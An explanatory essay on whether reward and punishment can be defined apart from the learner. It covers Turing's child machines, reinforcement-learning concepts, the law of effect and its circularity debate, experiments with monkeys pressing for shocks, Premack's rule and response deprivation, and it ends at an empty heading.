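# Reward and punishment as training signals for machines, and whether they can be defined apart from the learner

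## The question, and how a machine is trained by reward

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a machine learns from signals that follow its behaviour. The machine tries something, a signal arrives, and a fixed procedure changes the machine so that it will act somewhat differently next time, without anyone showing it the correct action. Engineers have trained programs to play Go this way, and they now use the method to shape the answers of the language models behind chatbots. They call the signals rewards and punishments, words that come from the training of animals and children. A biscuit is a reward for a dog partly because of what dogs are like. It is less clear what makes a numerical signal a reward for a machine, and whether a trainer can determine this without knowing anything about the machine.

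The mathematician Alan Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, gave one of the earliest answers. He estimated that sixty programmers would need about fifty years to write a program that could pass for an adult in conversation. He thought it would be quicker to write a program for a child's mind and then educate it. Some simple "child machines", he thought, could be built to learn from two signals. A punishment signal would make the events shortly before it unlikely to happen again, and a reward signal would make the events that led up to it more likely. Turing added that "these definitions do not presuppose any feelings on the part of the machine."

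The definition requires the machine to be built in a certain way, but not to feel pleasure or want anything. A lamp flashing in an empty room rewards nothing. The flash becomes a reward signal once somebody builds a machine that tends to repeat whatever it did before the flash. So even this minimal definition refers to the learner.

Turing's definition is also a little loose. It treats reward as a comparison (the act becomes more likely than before) but punishment as a level (the act is unlikely), so an act that was already rare would satisfy the punishment clause even if the signal had no effect. Turing probably meant nothing by the difference. Psychologists usually define both by comparison. A reinforcer is a consequence that in fact makes the behaviour it follows more frequent, and a punisher is one that makes it less frequent.

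### Turing's machine with two inputs

Two years earlier, Turing had described a design of this kind, the P-type machine, in his report *Intelligent Machinery*. Proudfoot, in *Child machines*, describes it as a Turing machine (an idealised computer that follows a table of instructions) whose program is incomplete at the start. When the machine reaches a situation for which the table has no entry, it fills the gap with a random entry, marks that entry as tentative and acts on it. The teacher's "pain" input cancels every tentative entry, which reopens the gaps, while the "pleasure" input makes every tentative entry permanent. Turing planned for the teacher to apply pain when the behaviour was wrong and pleasure when it was particularly right, so that wrong behaviour would gradually become rare.

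The words "pain" and "pleasure" tend to obscure some consequences of the rule. Pain leaves no record of what went wrong, so the machine may draw the same bad entry again a moment later. Pleasure preserves every entry that is tentative at the time, including those that contributed nothing to the success. If no entries are tentative, neither input has any effect.

Turing tried the scheme by hand because no suitable computer existed yet, and he found the result disappointing. Part of his method was to run the machine with the pain input switched on continuously, and Proudfoot quotes him as saying that it learned so slowly "that it needed a great deal of teaching". By 1950 he had a more general reason to expect slow learning. He argued that if the teacher can communicate only through rewards and punishments, the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed their number. His example was a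 child who has to discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" through a game of twenty questions in which every "no" is a blow. As a rough estimate, picking one word out of a thousand takes about ten yes-or-no answers, so thirty words of verse would take about three hundred, even with perfectly chosen questions.

He concluded that rewards and punishments could be only part of teaching. The machine would also need "unemotional" channels through which a teacher could give it orders in some symbolic language, and rewards and punishments would teach it to obey them. A teacher could in principle punish such a machine and explain why, but the P-type machine could not have used the explanation.

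Decades later Rouly, in *Artificial Intelligence Using P-Type Unorganised Machines*, built working versions: a simulated mouse, a robot rodent whose food was a battery charging station, and a maze full of simulated bugs. Out of 255 simulated mice with the learning mechanism, most failed to learn how to survive, several were marginal, and three did so well that Rouly had to end their runs for lack of time. Those three had learned to stay near the food and not explore. For the question of definition, the more useful part is how Rouly triggered the pleasure and pain inputs, which Turing's description had left to a human teacher. With no teacher present, Rouly specified pain separately for each creature's simulated physiology and treated pleasure as the reduction of one of its drives, such as hunger, so arriving at a charging station could trigger the pleasure input only in a creature with a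 battery to fill.

### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Present-day reinforcement learning keeps Turing's outline and names its parts. Haas's *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers, defines the agent as whatever learns and chooses actions, and the environment as everything outside the agent that it cannot change at will. A robot's own arm may count as environment. The policy is the learner's current rule for choosing actions. The reward signal is the number or event that the trainer delivers after the behaviour, whatever effect it has. The update rule is the fixed procedure that turns reward signals into changes in the learner.

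Separating the update rule from the policy resolves a puzzle that Turing raised. He asked how a machine could change its rules by learning if those rules are supposed to describe completely how it will react, whatever its history. He replied that the rules that change are "of a rather less pretentious kind, claiming only an ephemeral validity". He compared this to the Constitution of the United States, presumably because the Constitution stays in place while ordinary laws change under it. In the P-type machine, a fixed instruction to cancel or keep tentative entries changes the table of entries.

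Reward also differs from value, which is the reward a learner can expect in the future from where it stands now. Haas uses the making of coffee as an example. Drinking the coffee is rewarding and grinding the beans almost certainly isn't, but grinding has value because it leads to the drinking. Researchers usually write the value V of a situation as the expected sum

V = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. The expectation depends on the policy. For someone who habitually grinds the beans and then wanders off to answer the door, grinding is worth very little.

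Learners of this kind improve their estimates by means of the prediction error, the difference between the reward a learner gets and the reward it expected. The simplest procedure is to make a forecast, wait for the outcome and correct the forecast. A widely used method, temporal-difference learning, does not wait. Suppose that on Monday a forecaster gives a 90 per cent chance of rain on Saturday, and on Tuesday only 60 per cent. In Haas's retelling of this textbook example, the method lowers Monday's estimate straight away, without any news from Saturday. The formula for the error is

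δ = r + γV(next situation) − V(present situation)

and the learner moves its estimate for the present situation a small step in the direction of δ. Say that the coffee drinker values standing in the kitchen at 5, opens the tin and finds it empty. No reward has arrived, so r is 0, and the value of the new situation is about 0 as well. The error is −5. Nobody delivered a punishment, yet the estimate falls, and it falls only because of what the learner had expected.

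Something similar seems to happen in brains. In *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997) reported that the output of dopamine-releasing neurons in primates apparently signals changes or errors in the prediction of rewarding events. The parallel is limited, because a researcher designs a machine's reward signal, while no outside party assigns a score to the taste or warm touch an animal receives. Haas quotes the neuroscientists Juechems and Summerfield, who write that in animals the value of a stimulus "must be inferred by the agent, not conferred by the world". How brains infer that value remains in dispute.

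A language model fits the same scheme. Its policy is the set of probabilities it gives to possible outputs, which depend on its weights, the billions of adjustable numbers inside it. During training, the model receives a prompt and produces several answers by sampling from those probabilities. A checking program, or a second model trained on human judgements, scores each answer. The update rule then adjusts the weights slightly to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, and the cycle repeats many thousands of times. Ordinarily, the score is used to calculate the changes to the weights but never appears in the text the model processes.

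### Four places to look for a definition

A trainer could define a reward by the signal's form, such as a positive number or a pulse on the wire marked "pleasure", which anyone can check without knowing anything about the learner. But the form doesn't determine how the signal affects the learner. If an engineer swapped the two connections of a P-type machine, the pulse from the "pleasure" button would cancel entries instead of keeping them. Many modern update rules also subtract a reference value from each score, so a positive score can make an answer less likely.

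The trainer might appeal to intention instead. Haas describes the reward in machine learning as a means of communicating what the researcher wants the agent to achieve, and Turing's plan for when to apply pain and pleasure was also a statement of intent. Intention explains why the trainer sends a signal and what it means to complain that a reward has misfired. But if intention defined reward, many signals that change nothing, or change the wrong thing, would count as rewards.

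Most psychologists have defined reward by its effect on behaviour, and Turing mostly did the same in 1950. In *Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals* (2015), the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz likewise introduces rewards as things that induce learning, approach behaviour, choices and emotions. It isn't clear that these effects must occur together, since an object might attract an animal without teaching it anything. A trainer who defines reward by its effect also finds out whether a signal was a reward only after giving it.

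To know a signal's effect beforehand, the trainer needs some account of what the learner needs, what it has already learned, and how signals change it. Rouly's drives are such an account for very simple creatures. Turing's phrase about how the machine "has to be so constructed" falls somewhere between a definition by effect and a definition by the learner's make-up. The difference hardly matters to a builder, who can guarantee the effect by putting the mechanism in. It matters more to a trainer who takes over a language model that already has many habits from earlier training on text, because that trainer knows the update rule but may know rather little about the rest of the model's make-up.

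### Three ways to depend on the learner

The claim that reward "depends on the learner" is still ambiguous. A piano teacher might give a pupil a biscuit at the end of a lesson, hoping for more of the slow practice she has just heard.

The biscuit's effect may vary with the pupil's update rule, the procedure that turns a consequence into a change of habit. Suppose two children are equally hungry, have the same habits so far, and both take the biscuit to mean "well played". If their update rules differ, one may change how she practises after a single biscuit, while the other needs twenty.

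It may also vary with the learner's state, meaning everything the learner brings to the signal: needs, history, prior training and current policy. The same child finds the biscuit worth practising for before lunch but not after two helpings of pudding, though the way she learns and her understanding of the gift haven't changed.

Or the effect may depend on what the pupil takes the signal to mean, if she takes it to mean anything. Last week the teacher gave a biscuit to a boy who had played badly and cried. A pupil who saw that might take her own biscuit as consolation and give up slow practice, while another, just as hungry and just as quick to learn, might take it as praise and keep going.

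These categories overlap somewhat. A learner's reading of a signal depends on its history, so the reading could be counted as part of its state. It still deserves a separate name, because a state can change a signal's effect without the learner representing anything, as when a full stomach makes a biscuit less rewarding. The update rule and the state can also be hard to separate. Proudfoot reports that Turing hoped for a snowball effect, in which a machine that had learned many things would also be learning to learn more efficiently. Such a machine's written update rule would stay fixed while its response to a given signal changed with experience.

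In the P-type machine, reward and punishment depend on the learner in only two of these ways. The machine's update rule fixes which input cancels and which preserves, and its state (whether any entries are tentative) decides whether an input has anything to act on. The machine has no reading of either signal. In a passage that Proudfoot quotes, Turing expected that a machine at a later stage of education would come to recognise certain expressions of anger on the schoolmaster's face as so ominous that he no longer needed the cane. This may be only a learned association, which would belong to the machine's state. But if the machine represents the angry expression as a warning about what the schoolmaster will do next, it has a reading.

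Much of the dispute over whether reward can be defined apart from the learner arises because writers have different kinds of dependence in mind. Hardly anyone denies that reward depends on the update rule, since a signal that feeds into no update rule trains nothing. The claim that reward depends on the learner's state is substantial, but a trainer can test it by giving the same signal to learners with different histories. The claim that reward depends on the learner's reading of it is the most contentious for machines, because it requires the machine to represent its own rewards as meaning something, and a trainer cannot look that up in the code. Turing expected this difficulty, writing that the teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside".

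## Reward defined by its effect on behaviour

Reward can be defined by its effect on behaviour, which a trainer can observe without seeing inside the learner. If a piano pupil does slow practice more often because she gets biscuits afterwards, the biscuits count as a reward, whatever she feels about them. Psychologists adopted this kind of definition early in the twentieth century, and critics soon complained that it turned the best-known law of learning into a truism.

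### The law of effect

Edward Thorndike, an American psychologist who studied how animals solve problems, called his version the law of effect. *The History and Present Status of the Law of Effect* (Postman, 1947) reproduces the original wording. When an animal makes several responses to the same situation, those accompanied or closely followed by satisfaction become more firmly connected with that situation, other things being equal, and are more likely to recur when the situation returns. Discomfort weakens the connection. The greater the satisfaction or discomfort, the larger the change.

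Earlier writers, such as Herbert Spencer, had treated pleasure itself as the cause of learning. Spencer assumed that natural selection had matched pleasure with what is beneficial, and that pleasure opened the nerve channels behind whatever movement had just succeeded. Thorndike wanted terms that an observer could apply without guessing at an animal's feelings. He defined a satisfying state of affairs as one that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to attain or preserve, and a discomforting state as one that it avoids and abandons.

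Thorndike's terms still leave a gap between what an animal seeks and what teaches it. A rat might approach a certain kind of object whenever it sees one but never repeat the behaviour that brought the object into view. B. F. Skinner closed this gap with a definition. In a 1938 passage that Meehl quotes in *On the Circularity of the Law of Effect* (1950), he wrote that a reinforcing stimulus is "defined as such by its power to produce the resulting change" in the strength of the response.

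A punisher is defined by a drop in the behaviour instead of a rise. *Rethinking Reinforcement* (Baum, 2012) describes a standard case, citing work by Nathan Azrin and William Holz, among others. When a pigeon's pecks at a key produce both food and electric shocks, the pigeon usually pecks less than it does without the shocks. The shock qualifies as a punisher because of that drop, whether or not it hurts.

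### The charge of circularity

Suppose a rat has taken to turning right in a maze. A visitor asks why, and the experimenter answers that right turns brought a reward. The visitor asks how he knows it was a reward, and he points out that the rat has taken to turning right. The complaint behind this exchange runs as follows:

1. A reward is, by definition, whatever strengthens the behaviour it follows.
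2. According to the law of effect, rewards strengthen the behaviour they follow.
3. Put the definition in place of the word "rewards", and the law becomes "whatever strengthens the behaviour it follows strengthens the behaviour it follows".
4. No observation could contradict that sentence, so it can neither predict nor explain anything an animal does.

Postman gave the critic's version as "The animal does what it does because it does it", which he thought was probably not entirely fair. But he argued that researchers can usually find out whether something satisfies an animal only by running a learning experiment, and that they cannot then cite the satisfaction as the cause of the learning. He added that Thorndike and his associates had made no serious attempt to check their rewards separately, and had assumed that the words "Right" and "Wrong", or small gains and losses of money, would satisfy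 and annoy people.

Meehl thought the charge that the law of effect is circular was mistaken, but he put it in a more troublesome form than the law's critics had. Whenever an animal acts, something changes, if only the sensations from its own muscles. So if an action becomes more frequent, some change will always have followed it, and a defender of the law can always name that change as the reinforcer, which means no experiment could refute the law.

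The psychologist Ernest Hilgard argued in 1948 that Thorndike's own definitions are not circular, because an observer can establish what an animal seeks and avoids without looking at what it learns. Thorndike's law of effect is then a factual claim that could turn out false, for example if animals eagerly approached something that never strengthened the behaviour leading to it. This argument seems right, but it doesn't apply to Skinner's definition, which makes no use of seeking and avoiding.

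### Meehl's answer

Meehl considered ways of defining reinforcers without reference to learning, and rejected each one. Pleasure could not define them for animals, which cannot report it, or for people whose motives are unconscious. A physical property common to all reinforcers seemed very unlikely to be found, and anyone searching for one would already need a list of reinforcers to examine. The reduction of some bodily drive looked more promising, but physiologists could not yet specify even what hunger consisted of, and they knew almost nothing about why turning off a light would reward a rat. (Rouly could use drive reduction for his simulated mice because he had written the drives himself.) So Meehl kept defining reinforcers by their effect on behaviour, and tried to show that this definition could still support a law with factual content.

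He imagined a scientist from Mars who has never wanted anything, watching a rat run a T-shaped maze. At first the rat turns left and right about equally often, but after many runs it turns right almost every time. The Martian notices several things that happen only when the rat turns right. The turn brings the rat closer to a green wall, twists its body to the right, and puts it in a box with knots in the wood. It also takes the rat nearer the North Pole, nearer a dynamo across the campus, and to a cup of sunflower seeds. The Martian varies these one at a time with a series of rats and finds that only the seeds make much difference to which way they turn.

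On some days, however, the rat's preference breaks down, and it often doesn't eat the seeds either. The Martian traces this to how long the rat has gone without food. He can now state a narrow law, which Meehl called a situational reinforcement law and wrote in general form: on maintenance schedule M (say, 23 hours without food), ending response R in setting S with stimulus S¹ is followed by an increase in the strength of R in that setting. The law could easily have been false, as it would have been with the green wall as the stimulus.

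The Martian then finds that hungry rats will also learn to pull chains, press levers and roll marbles for the seeds. Meehl uses the term "trans-situational reinforcer" for a stimulus that strengthens every response the animal can learn. In practice, this avoids circularity because the experimenter can use one situation to predict another. After finding that sunflower seeds strengthen right turns in the maze, he predicts that they will strengthen lever pressing before any rat has pressed a lever for them, and he is wrong if pressing doesn't increase.

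To make the prediction testable Meehl had to say which responses are learnable without mentioning reinforcement. He counted a response as learnable if experience of any kind can increase it, as opposed to surgery, drugs or growing up. He could then state two laws:

- **The weak law of effect:** all reinforcers are trans-situational. If a stimulus strengthens one learnable response, it will strengthen the others.
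- **The strong law of effect:** every learned increase in the strength of a response requires a trans-situational reinforcer.

The weak law fails if a stimulus strengthens one response but cannot strengthen another that the animal is known to be able to learn. The strong law fails if an animal learns something when no such reinforcer was present. Meehl called the strong law a "rash inductive leap" and did not defend it. He aimed only to show that it could be false, and so was not merely a consequence of definitions.

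Meehl also allowed exceptions to the weak law. He thought it would probably be next to impossible to teach a very hungry cat to carry fresh liver across a room, put it in a box and come back for food, because the cat would eat the liver. Such exceptions can shield a failing law from disproof if the experimenter blames an interfering habit every time a reward doesn't work, so Meehl required that the interfering response be identified by experiment. Baum recounts how Breland and Breland (1961) later met the problem on a larger scale when they used food to train several species and food-getting habits intruded. Pigs rooted at wooden coins as if they were food, and raccoons "washed" them. Food clearly affected what these animals did, but it didn't produce the behaviour the trainers were rewarding.

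### Whether the law needed rescuing

Later writers took up a puzzle in Meehl's argument. Before introducing the Martian, he had already argued that the definition was not circular in either ordinary sense. Skinner's definition does not use the word it defines, since one can measure whether a response has become stronger without any idea of reinforcement, and nobody had tried to prove the law by assuming it. If he was right, it isn't obvious why he needed trans-situational reinforcers. "Sunflower seeds strengthen right turns in hungry rats" is a factual claim, and not a circular one, even if seeds strengthen nothing else. Generality does make the law more useful and explanatory.

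That objection seems logically correct, but it doesn't explain why people felt uneasy. If an experimenter has only a list of separate findings, then explaining a rat's right turns by citing a reward says little more than that the rat turned right. The explanation says more if the same seeds have also trained other rats to do other things. Meehl compared this to explaining a patient's symptoms by infection with the tuberculosis bacillus, which omits the details of the mechanism but connects the case to many others.

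Paniagua (1985), in *The Relational Definition of Reinforcement*, instead accepted that Skinner's definition is circular. Others had tried to remove the circularity by treating the definition as a way of pointing at changes in behaviour, as a convention about how to use a word, or as something testable. Paniagua argued that this is unnecessary, because the definition is circular by virtue of being relational, and relational definitions in physics, genetics and economics are circular too. Similarly, it is a tautology that parents have children, but it is still informative to say that a particular woman is a parent. "Reinforcers reinforce" can likewise be a tautology even though it takes a discovery to learn that sunflower seeds are a reinforcer for a particular rat. The disagreement with Meehl is then mostly about which sentence should be called the "law of effect".

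Skinner came to deny that the law of effect was a theory. Baum quotes him as writing in 1950 that it "simply specifies a procedure for altering the probability of a chosen response." A procedure is neither true nor false, so it cannot be a tautology, and one can only test whether it works with a given stimulus and animal. However, showing that the procedure works doesn't explain why it does.

Baum points out that Skinner did have a theory, which was that a reinforcer strengthens whatever behaviour it follows simply because it comes soon afterwards. Baum's counterexample is a man who is watching television when a pizza arrives but doesn't watch more television as a result. In the laboratory, a hungry pigeon fed every 12 seconds regardless of what it does begins to flap its wings and approach the window early in each interval, then stops before the food comes. The food changed the bird's behaviour,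 but it did not strengthen the flapping by closely following it.

To apply the definition, a trainer needs to know not only that a response increased when food followed it, but also what happens when the response occurs without food, or when food arrives without the response. Baum describes an experiment by Reid (1958), who trained rats and pigeons with food, and students with tokens, and then withheld both until the responses died out. When he gave a single piece of food or a single token without requiring a response, a burst of responding followed at once. In ordinary training each pellet follows one press and precedes the next, so an observer who only counts presses can't tell whether the food is strengthening past behaviour or prompting more of it.

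Baum concludes that prompting, which he calls induction, is the only process involved, and that the concept of reinforcement is "almost certainly incorrect". The experiments he cites may not require so strong a conclusion, since a pellet could both strengthen behaviour and prompt it. He objects to the idea of a strengthening process, which a definition by effect does not assume. He agrees that lever pressing increases when food depends on it, which is enough to make food a reinforcer in Skinner's sense.

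### Monkeys that pressed a lever for electric shocks

Food for a hungry rat is an easy case, because almost everyone would have called it a reward in advance. But in the late 1960s researchers reported that squirrel monkeys would go on responding, apparently indefinitely, when the only programmed result was a fairly intense electric shock. Barrett (1980) reviews these experiments and adds his own in *Behavioral Interactions Under Noxious Environments*. Kelleher and Morse (1968) found that a 10-milliamp shock kept the monkeys responding in much the same pattern as food would have, but suppressed responding in the same monkeys when it came on a different schedule.

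"Schedule" here means the rule that determines which responses produce the event, whereas Meehl had used the word for the feeding regime. On a fixed-interval schedule, the first response after a set time produces the event. On a fixed-ratio schedule, the event follows a set number of responses, such as ten or thirty, however long the animal takes to make them.

Barrett sat each monkey in a restraint chair with a lever and delivered shocks lasting a fifth of a second through electrodes on its tail. He usually began by teaching the monkey to avoid shocks by pressing the lever. Shocks came every 5 seconds unless it pressed, and each press postponed the next shock by 25 seconds. Then he made pressing produce the shocks. In some experiments he ran both rules together for five to ten days before removing the avoidance rule. He usually kept each condition for at least 15 to 20 sessions before changing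 it.

Barrett's most telling evidence came from single sessions. While one signal was on, the first press after five minutes produced only a 9-milliamp shock, and the monkey pressed at a high rate. While another signal was on, the first press after five minutes produced food, but every thirtieth press also produced a 9-milliamp shock, and the monkey pressed much less. The shock was therefore strong enough to affect behaviour. In another comparison, he alternated five-minute food schedules with five-minute shock schedules, and the rates and patterns of pressing were similar under both.

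These records come from individual animals, and the two halves of the session differed in more than one way because only one included food. This was hard to avoid, since an animal must already be pressing before a shock can suppress it. Barrett reports findings by McKearney (1968, 1969) that changing the intensity of the shock or the length of the schedule altered responding as changing the amount of food or the food schedule would. This is evidence against the possibility that the monkeys were pressing out of habit and the shocks contributed nothing. Byrd (1969) obtained comparable performances in cats.

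The monkeys' histories clearly mattered, though no single history seems essential. Stretch, Orloff and Dalrymple (1968), in *Maintenance of responding by fixed-interval schedule of electric shock presentation*, started with two monkeys that had been pressing steadily to avoid shock. Kelleher and Morse, according to Barrett, also got the effect after training with food. Morse, Mead and Kelleher (1967), in *Modulation of Elicited Behavior by a Fixed-Interval Schedule of Electric Shock Presentation*, got it without either kind of training. They gave shocks every 60 seconds, which by themselves provoked responses, mostly just after each shock. The timing of the responses then gradually shifted, especially once responses could also produce the shock on a 30-second interval schedule. A monkey has to respond before the consequences of responding can affect it. On Barrett's reading of the early work,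 the monkeys in all these cases were already responding at a fairly high rate, which the shock schedule could then reshape and maintain.

The schedule also mattered, which suggests an explanation in which shock is still a punisher. On an interval schedule, the next shock is more likely to fall due during a long pause than a short one. If its timing is unrelated to the monkey's pressing, it is 60 times as likely to fall due during a 60-second pause as during a one-second pause. Shocks would therefore tend to follow presses that end long pauses. If the shocks punish pausing, the monkey would pause less and press faster. A ratio schedule has no such bias, because each press counts the same however long the monkey waited before it.

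An abstract reproduced in Behaviorist Book Club's *ABA Fundamentals* partly supports this idea. The experimenters required as many presses in each ratio period as the monkey had just made in an interval period. Two of three monkeys kept responding for more than 80 sessions. When the experimenters broke the link between the two periods, only one monkey kept responding in the ratio period. The pauses just before shock were longer on the interval schedule, and the experimenters concluded that such differences "may be major determinants" of the effect. One monkey's persistence suggests that these differences don't fully explain it.

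Baum's explanation is that avoidance training had tied lever pressing to shock, so a shock prompts pressing, which produces another shock. This fits the monkeys that began with avoidance, and it might also fit those whose responses were first provoked by shocks. It is harder to apply to monkeys that had learned to press for food, since nothing in that training would obviously make pressing a reaction to shock.

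If the monkeys press more often because pressing produces shocks, then by this definition shock is a reinforcer of pressing, whether they liked it, had stopped minding it or took it as a sign of something else. But the classification does depend on which behaviour the observer measures. If the explanation from pauses is right, someone who counts presses will record a reinforcer, while someone who times the pauses will record the same shocks as a punisher.

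The monkey results are also a problem for Meehl's weak law. Shock did not reliably reinforce even the same lever press when the schedule changed, though a shock that had passed his test on one response might have been expected to reinforce others. Meehl had expected exceptions, and thought that researchers could specify them and find what they had in common. His formula already included variables for the feeding regime, the response, the setting and the stimulus. The monkey results mean it also needs the animal's training and the schedule on which the stimulus is delivered. "Shock is a reinforcer" has to become something like "for this monkey, after avoidance training, a 9-milliamp shock on a five-minute interval schedule maintains lever pressing while this signal is on".

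A trainer can establish a statement of that kind by trying it, without any theory of what goes on inside the monkey. Applying it to a second monkey is riskier, because that animal may match the first in species, age and appetite and still have learned something different about levers. Meehl thought it irrational to want a definition that would tell us "what the world is like before we investigate it". That is fair as a point about definitions, but a trainer still needs to predict what will work as a reward. The psychologist David Premack proposed basing that prediction on what the learner does when it is free to choose.

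## Predicting what will reward a given learner

A toy that rewards one child may do nothing for another, or for the same child on a different day, as Timberlake and Farmer-Dougan (1991) point out in *Reinforcement in Applied Settings*. A teacher might promise a child ten minutes with a toy train for finishing a page of sums, because it worked the day before. Under Skinner's definition, she can tell whether the train is a reinforcer only after seeing its effect on the child's behavior, but she has to choose the reward beforehand. In practice, people who use rewards in schools and clinics mostly rely on experience and trial and error.

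Some researchers have made the search for rewards more systematic by testing each learner's preferences. Egel (1981) asked developmentally disabled children to rank possible rewards, then used those they ranked highest. Pace and colleagues (1985) measured how severely disabled children approached 16 different stimuli. Both methods are close to Thorndike's idea that a satisfying thing is one the animal seeks. Timberlake and Farmer-Dougan think these methods, though tailored to the individual, leave a good deal unsolved. The tests take time and can disturb the behaviour the trainer is trying to manage. Trainers who use them still assume, as Meehl did, that a reinforcer found in one situation will work in the next. A teacher also can't work out from a ranking how many sums to ask for, or how long the child should then have the train.

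### Premack's rule

Premack (1959), in *Toward Empirical Behavior Laws*, treated rewards as activities instead of objects. A rat that presses a bar for a pellet gets to eat, and a child who finishes her sums gets to play with the train. He proposed that one activity will reinforce another if and only if the learner does more of the first than of the second when free to do either. A hungry rat eats more than it presses bars, so eating reinforces pressing. To apply the rule, a trainer needs only the free-choice baseline, a record of how much the learner does of each activity when all are freely available. She doesn't need to know anything about hunger, pleasure or nutrition.

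If the rule is right, eating has no special status, and a learner who prefers another activity should eat more in order to do it. Premack tested this on the 33 children of a first-grade class. He put a pinball machine beside a dispenser that supplied chocolates one at a time, and let each child use both for 15 minutes. About three-fifths of the children played more than they ate. A few days later, half of these players could operate the machine only after eating a chocolate. They ate an average of 25.5 more chocolates than before, though the median was 19 and one child ate 81 more. The other half could play freely but had to play to get each chocolate, and they ate 5 more. Among the children who had preferred chocolate, those who now had to play for it made about 9 more plays, against 2 in the comparison group.

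The groups were small. Some children just stood at the machine that wouldn't work, so the experimenter gave them hints such as "Remember, there are two games." The hints stopped once a child had eaten a chocolate and then played, so they may explain the first chocolate but are unlikely to explain the next dozen or so. Sawisch and Denny (1973), in *Reversing the reinforcement contingencies of eating and keypecking behaviors*, got a similar result with pigeons in another laboratory. Their birds pecked a key more than they ate free grain, and ate progressively more of it once they had to eat to get access to the key.

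The pinball experiment compared children who already had different preferences. Premack also changed the preferences of rats and so reversed which activity rewarded the other, as he describes in a later account, *Reward and Punishment versus Freedom*. Rats that had plenty of food and water spent more time running in a wheel than drinking. When he locked the wheel and let them unlock it by licking a water tube, they drank three or four times as much as before. He then deprived the rats of some water, so that they preferred drinking to running, and they ran more than usual to get a drink. The wheel and the water were the same throughout, but the deprivation had changed how much the rats would run and drink when left alone.

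An activity in the middle of a learner's ranking can reward activities below it but not those above it. Premack gave four monkeys several gadgets to play with, and all four monkeys operated a hinged door most, a lever less, and a crank least. The chance to press the lever made them turn the crank more but did not make them operate the door more. Premack concluded that the question of whether something is a reward is incomplete without adding "With respect to what other response?"

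Premack had a matching rule for punishment: an activity is punished when it leads to the learner being forced to perform a less likely one. In an experiment by his student James Terhune, mildly thirsty rats preferred drinking to running and running to pressing a lever. Terhune fitted the running wheel with a motor that could force the rats to run. When pressing the lever started the motor, the rats pressed more. When drinking started it, they drank less. The same forced running reinforced pressing and punished drinking in the same animals. An experimenter could not have predicted which it would do from any property of the running itself, such as whether it was unpleasant.

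### When the likelier activity fails to reward

*What Is the Necessary and Sufficient Condition for Reinforcement* (Eisenberger, Karpman and Trattner, 1967) reports an experiment in which Premack's rule failed for many of the college students tested. For five minutes, each student could turn a wheel or press a bar at will. For the next five, the wheel stayed locked unless the student pressed the bar, which freed it for ten seconds. Of the 39 students, 36 had spent more time on the wheel in the first period, so by Premack's rule all 36 should have pressed the bar more in the second. Of the 18 who had pressed it least in the first period, 14 did, compared with only 7 of the 18 who had pressed it most.

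The students who already pressed the bar often had little reason to change. At their usual rate, they kept the wheel unlocked, on average, for about as long as they had turned it before. Eisenberger and colleagues suspected that the wheel rewarded pressing only when a student who kept pressing at the usual rate would get less time turning the wheel than usual. If so, the students' preference for the wheel might not matter at all, and even the less popular activity could serve as a reward if access to it was limited enough.

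They tried this by swapping the two activities, so that students now had to turn the wheel ten times for each press of the bar. Of 27 students, 21 both preferred the wheel and would have lost some of their usual bar pressing unless they turned the wheel more. Sixteen of those 21 did turn it more, and the median for the group rose from 323 eighth-turns to 695. Having less chance to press the bar does not seem to explain the increase, because when the experimenters told another group not to press the bar at all, the eight students with comparable baselines all turned the wheel less. However, the experimenters had explained the ten-for-one rule in advance, and some students may have taken it as a hint about what they were supposed to do.

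### The response-deprivation condition

William Timberlake and James Allison later developed this idea into a general condition, known as response deprivation. In the form that Timberlake and Farmer-Dougan give, a schedule will reinforce an activity if

I/C > Oi/Oc

The "instrumental" activity is the one the trainer wants more of, and the "contingent" activity is the one the learner gets to do in return. I is the amount of the instrumental activity the schedule requires each time, and C is the amount of the contingent activity the learner then gets. Oi and Oc are the amounts of the instrumental and contingent activities in the free-choice baseline.

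Suppose a child with a free evening reads for 10 minutes and plays for 60. Her parents want her to read more, so they require 5 minutes of reading for every 10 minutes of play. Reading is the instrumental activity, so I/C is 5/10, or 0.5, while Oi/Oc is 10/60, or about 0.17. The condition holds, so her reading should increase. If she read for her usual 10 minutes, she would earn only 20 minutes of play, 40 fewer than she wants. To get the full hour, she would have to read for 30 minutes. She will probably settle for something in between.

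Premack would have predicted that too, since she likes playing more than reading. But suppose her parents want her to play more and require 10 minutes of play for each minute of reading. Play is now the instrumental activity, so I/C is 10/1, or 10, and Oi/Oc is 60/10, or 6. Since 10 is greater than 6, play should increase. Her usual hour of play would earn her only 6 minutes of reading, and she would have to play for 100 minutes to get the 10 she would choose. Reading would then reward play even though she normally reads far less than she plays, which cannot happen under Premack's rule.

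The condition also identifies cases where play shouldn't reward reading. If one minute of reading earned 10 minutes of play, I/C would be 0.1, which is below 0.17. The child's usual reading would earn her 100 minutes of play, more than she wants, so she would have no reason to read more.

The condition uses only ratios, so the trainer can measure reading in pages and play in minutes, as long as each activity has the same unit in the baseline and in the schedule. Premack's rule compares different activities directly. He counted plays and chocolates in the pinball experiment but later argued for measuring every activity by its duration, which is awkward for something as brief as a lever press. The condition also explains why his rule worked as often as it did. According to Timberlake and Farmer-Dougan, he most often required one unit of the first activity for one unit of the second. I/C is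 then 1, which is greater than Oi/Oc exactly when the contingent activity is the more likely of the two.

The theory behind the condition treats the free-choice baseline as a balance that the learner tries to restore, which is why later versions are called "disequilibrium" theory. A schedule can upset the balance by giving too little of an activity or by imposing too much. If I/C is less than Oi/Oc and the learner has to do the contingent activity, the instrumental one should decrease. Timberlake and Farmer-Dougan explain the technique of overcorrection this way. A girl who slams the front door has to close it quietly ten times in a row, much more often than she would choose to, and she then slams it less often.

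If a schedule makes the learner alternate strictly between two activities, the same arrangement can be called reward or punishment depending on which behaviour the observer counts, as with the monkeys that pressed a lever for shocks. On the parents' second schedule, the child would play more than before and read less. An observer recording play would say that reading had rewarded it, and one recording reading would say that play had punished it.

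### Hungry rats that ate in order to run

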